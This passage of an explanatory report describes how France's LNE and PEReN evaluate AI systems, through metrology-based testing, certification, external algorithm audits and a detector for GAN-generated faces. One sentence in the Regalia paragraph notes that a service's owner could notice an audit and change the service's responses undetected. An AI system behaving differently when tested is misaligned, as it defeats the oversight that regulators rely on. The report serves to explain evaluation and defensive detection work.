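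Grenon has said little in public about AI. His editorial in LNE's annual report for 2025 covers a 5% rise in orders, a new platform for quantum measurement and BYCYB, a cybersecurity subsidiary that LNE founded with the company CRYPT.ON IT, but doesn't mention AI. In LNE's *Rapport recherche 2025*, he included AI evaluation in a list of subjects his laboratories were working on, but the highlights he chose were an atomic clock in orbit and the quantum platform. The anniversary statement also mentions AI evaluation in a list. Signing the 2024 agreement with Inria is still his most substantial public act on the subject.

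Agnes Delaborde runs the LNE department that evaluates AI and cybersecurity. According to *Agnes Delaborde* (2025), a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), she previously worked at the CNRS and Sorbonne University. At LNE she has coordinated projects on language processing and on agricultural, industrial and medical robots. She also helps state bodies, including the labour ministry and the nuclear safety authority, understand the legal requirements for AI. The conference listed her under both LNE and INESIA in April 2025, less than three months after the government announced the institute.

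She had a team of fifteen engineers and PhDs at the time, plus doctoral students and trainees. LNE counts more than 1,500 AI evaluations over 15 years, which is about 100 a year, or roughly seven per person for a team of fifteen. Many of them must have been fairly small, unless LNE counts each system in a comparison separately.

### What measurement science brings to AI

Metrology, the science of measurement, is mostly about how far to trust a number. LNE has a microscope that measures how well a material conducts heat at a scale of a few dozen nanometres. Its researchers recently calibrated the microscope with a new reference sample, with a conductivity within the range they wanted to measure. They also took readings without a laser that had been disturbing the temperature. These changes, with a better statistical method, halved the uncertainty to around 10%. A reading of 5 units now means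 that the true value is probably between 4.5 and 5.5.

To evaluate an AI system, the tester likewise has to define the task, collect reference data with known answers, choose a metric and state the uncertainty of the result. The reference data are often the hardest part. LNE can measure the melting point of a zinc sample to within 0.1°C, and another laboratory can check it, but the reference translation of a sentence has to come from human translators. They may disagree, and their disagreement limits how precisely anyone can score a translation system.

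Checking some AI tasks is more like measuring zinc than judging a translation. European rules class a material as a nanomaterial if at least half its particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres, and laboratories increasingly use AI to measure the particles in microscope images. In the second half of 2025 NanoMesureFrance, an association that LNE co-founded, organised a comparison of such software. Sixteen members and the European Commission's research centre tried their own programs on the same five samples and sets of images. If one program put the share of particles in that size range at 48% and another at 52%, only the second result would class the powder as a nanomaterial. The International Network's joint tests apply the same method to language models, where it is much harder to tell which laboratory is right.

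### Two LNE evaluations

In 2025, LNE began work on ARCHER, a five-year project on language AI for defence funded by the European Defence Fund. Three European consortia compete on the same tasks. Their systems have to transcribe recordings, read text in images, translate, and identify the subject or situation in a piece of content. The material may include rare languages and background noise. LNE helps set the terms of the evaluation and analyse the results. It held a trial round in 2025 to check the process, and the first real round is planned for 2026.

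The usual metric for transcription is the word error rate. Suppose human transcribers produce a reference text of 1,000 words, and a system replaces 60 of them with wrong words, leaves out 30 and inserts 10 that nobody said. Those 100 errors give an error rate of 10%. If the 1,000 words come from only ten speakers, and the system does very badly with one of them, the rate could be quite different with another ten. The tester therefore has to compare results speaker by speaker to estimate the uncertainty, because treating every word as a separate trial would make the score look more precise than it is.

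The word error rate also gives every word equal weight. If the system drops "not" from "the bridge is not safe", the rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, but a commander reading a translation of that transcript will see the opposite of what the speaker said. Olivier Galibert, who leads LNE's part of ARCHER, said the team had defined combined indicators that summarise performance on complex tasks in a few figures. These could in principle give such a mistake more weight. LNE can't decide how much more by measurement alone, because that is a judgement about what soldiers need. LNE is also developing a protocol, which it calls an "oracle", to explore how people and the machine interact.

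LNE tested AI for industrial robots in ULTIMATE, a European project coordinated by Thales that ended in 2025. The AI was hybrid, combining machine learning with rules written by experts. In one test, a robot worked alongside a person, and LNE assessed its productivity and safety. In the other, a robot had to identify and sort objects alone.

LNE's researchers filmed a real situation and built a digital twin, or simulated copy, of it. Daniel Caon, who led the work at LNE, said they could change the intensity, direction and colour of the lighting, and the appearance, gestures and movements of the human operator. This is hard to do in a factory, where a worker could be hurt if the robot arm failed to detect them. Simulation also makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. If the robot recognises an operator under white light but not under yellow, and nothing else has changed, the researchers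 know that the lighting caused the failure.

Five light levels, four directions, three colours, ten operators and ten gestures already make 6,000 combinations, which a computer can simulate but which are too many to test in a factory. However, a robot that behaves well in the simulation may behave badly on a dusty factory floor that the simulation doesn't reproduce. LNE's account of the project describes the method but gives no scores, so readers can't judge from it how serious this problem was.

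### Certification and the AI Act

Since 2021 LNE has also offered to certify the processes by which companies design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI systems. Unlike a test of a robot, this certification assesses how the developer works, and a methodical developer can still produce a system that fails. It is useful alongside testing because a test result applies to only one version of a system, while a sound process should also cover the next. A hospital buying software that changes every few months would reasonably want both.

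LNE does technical work to help apply the AI Act. In April 2025 it joined a group of evaluators at the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to make test methods more consistent. It is also one of six partners in NoLeFa-84, a Commission-funded project named after Article 84 of the Act, which covers testing support for national authorities. These authorities will have to check AI products already on sale, and many have never tested one. LNE is responsible for developing the project's evaluation tools and choosing the case studies for trying them out.

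LNE is designing tools for inspectors under the AI Act and also helps companies prepare for inspections. In the European project LLMs4EU, it jointly leads the creation of a network of test centres for language models, covering energy, telecommunications, tourism, public services and science. The project will also give companies good-quality data for building models that comply with the Act.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because testing laboratories have long served both manufacturers and the State, and LNE holds 39 accreditations from Cofrac, the French body that checks laboratories' competence. But LNE depends on commercial income, and Grenon's plan through 2030 particularly emphasizes managing by profit margin. An AI company that dislikes a strict test could take its business to another laboratory. Common European methods would give it less reason to switch, since the other laboratory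 would have to apply the same test.

The economy ministry oversees LNE, which signed a contract with the State on 13 June 2025 setting its objectives until 2029. LNE's defence work is growing. It is an observer in Pendragon, a French project for a robotic combat unit, and will jointly run an industry working group on what makes intelligent systems hard to evaluate and approve for use.

### PEReN and its powers

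A company that hires LNE can hand over its system and explain how it works, but PEReN often has to study services whose owners have not requested a review. It therefore needs engineers who can analyze an algorithm from the outside.

The government created PEReN by a decree of 31 August 2020. The Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition regulator, describes it as a national service under the joint authority of the ministers for the economy, culture and digital technology. Those ministers approve its work programme each year. PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2023* shows staff growth as an index rather than a headcount, but PEReN reached its original recruitment target that year. It had nearly 70 projects in 2023, about three times as many as in 2021. The European Commission used a similar model for its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, according to PEReN's 2022 report, published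 by Vie publique.

Nicolas Deffieux was already director of PEReN in 2022, when ActuIA quoted him on its effect on regulation. He signed the 2023 report, which came out in 2024, but it is unclear whether he was still in office in December 2026.

PEReN gives regulators tools, studies and advice, but the regulators decide whether a company has broken the law. A law of October 2021, amended in May 2024, also allows PEReN to collect public data automatically for its own experiments. The latest decree on how it may do so is dated 27 August 2025 (Journal officiel, 2025). The data protection authority had given its opinion eleven months earlier, according to the French government's English version of the decree.

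The French government (2025) told the Commission that PEReN could collect publicly accessible data from the services within its remit, wherever their owners are established. These services include the "core platform services" in the EU's Digital Markets Act, such as search engines and social networks. This power is useful to France because it mostly uses American platforms. But PEReN collects only what any visitor could see, which for a chatbot includes its answers but not its parameters or training data.

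### Detecting artificial faces

PEReN's best-documented work on AI-generated content is a tool it built with Viginum. People who run networks of fake accounts need believable profile pictures, and in 2023 the most convincing artificial faces came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two neural networks, one that generates images and one that tries to tell them from real photographs. Engineers train the two together so that each improves by competing with the other, then use the first to produce faces of people who don't exist.

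The tool takes a picture of a face and estimates the probability that a GAN made it. PEReN retrained several detection models for different uses. The most accurate model needs a lot of computing power, while a simpler one can handle a large stream of images but makes more mistakes. PEReN also tried to identify the type of GAN behind each image, since a shared source might link fake accounts. This was harder, and the results were less accurate.

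PEReN's description contains no accuracy figures, but an invented example shows why both a fast and a slow model are useful. Suppose Viginum checks 100,000 profile pictures, 1,000 of them artificial. A fast model catches 90% of the artificial faces and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones. It flags 900 artificial faces and 1,980 real ones, so more than two thirds of its alarms are false. Analysts then run the slow model on only those 2,880 pictures. If it recognises 95% of the artificial faces and clears 95% of the real ones, 855 artificial and 99 real faces remain, a list that human investigators can check.

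Even a perfect detector would not prove that an account is fake, because an honest user may prefer an artificial portrait. It would also miss manipulators who steal real photographs. Viginum would still need to look at what the accounts post and whether they act together.

The detector also became outdated quickly. Diffusion models, which can create an image from a written description, became widely popular at the end of 2022. PEReN expected them to replace GANs and studied whether its methods would work on them too. Roche's remark to deputies in 2026 that deepfakes were not so difficult to detect is therefore true only as long as someone keeps updating the detectors. Updating them is probably PEReN's most useful contribution to the State's efforts against information manipulation, because Viginum's analysts can't do their own work and also retrain a model every time the technology changes.

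### Auditing an algorithm from outside

Much of PEReN's other work concerns recommendation algorithms, which choose the next video or product to show. Arcom, the broadcasting regulator, has to check that video-on-demand services give prominence to French and European works. Each subscriber sees a different home page, so checking one isn't enough. PEReN built a tool that automates the checks and accounts for this personalisation. In a separate project, it created fictitious web users, each defined by a set of cookies, to study how sites treat different people.

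Measuring the diversity of recommendations is harder than counting French titles, because ten videos with different titles may all be about football. PEReN therefore developed a measure that uses a tree of categories, in which two football videos are close together and a football video and a cookery lesson are far apart. The measure also accounts for what the user has already watched, so a few cookery lessons add more variety for somebody who watches only football than for somebody who already watches cookery videos. PEReN tested the measure on a dataset, but this does not show that it works on a real platform.

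Inria has worked on similar audits in Regalia, a project led by Benoît Rottembourg that develops methods and software for examining platforms' algorithms. Inria and PEReN were therefore working on the same subject before INESIA existed. Regalia's methods could also help with AI models, since the paired comparison suggested for recruitment software works on a chatbot's answers too. But the service's owner may notice the test and change how the service responds, and a researcher who can't see the model has few ways to detect this.

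Deffieux has said more about AI than Grenon, though mainly about his own team's work. In his introduction to the 2023 report, he wrote that PEReN had tested generative AI systems in public use, analysed open-source models, reviewed research on evaluation and built detectors for false content. He expected these projects to shape PEReN's work for years. He wrote that the State needed such skills to analyse the new systems and understand their limits, not to deploy them. He also offered PEReN's expertise to the Paris AI summit, months before the government announced INESIA. He did not discuss the dangers of the most advanced models, or how an evaluator should decide that one is safe.

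PEReN publishes much of its code, including a library for testing models that handle both text and images, so outsiders can check and reuse it. Other projects are too confidential to appear in its annual report. PEReN receives more requests than it can meet and has had to postpone some. In its report for 2023, it asked for permanent resources of its own instead of relying on the DGE, and expressed some hope that new government pay rules for digital specialists would help.
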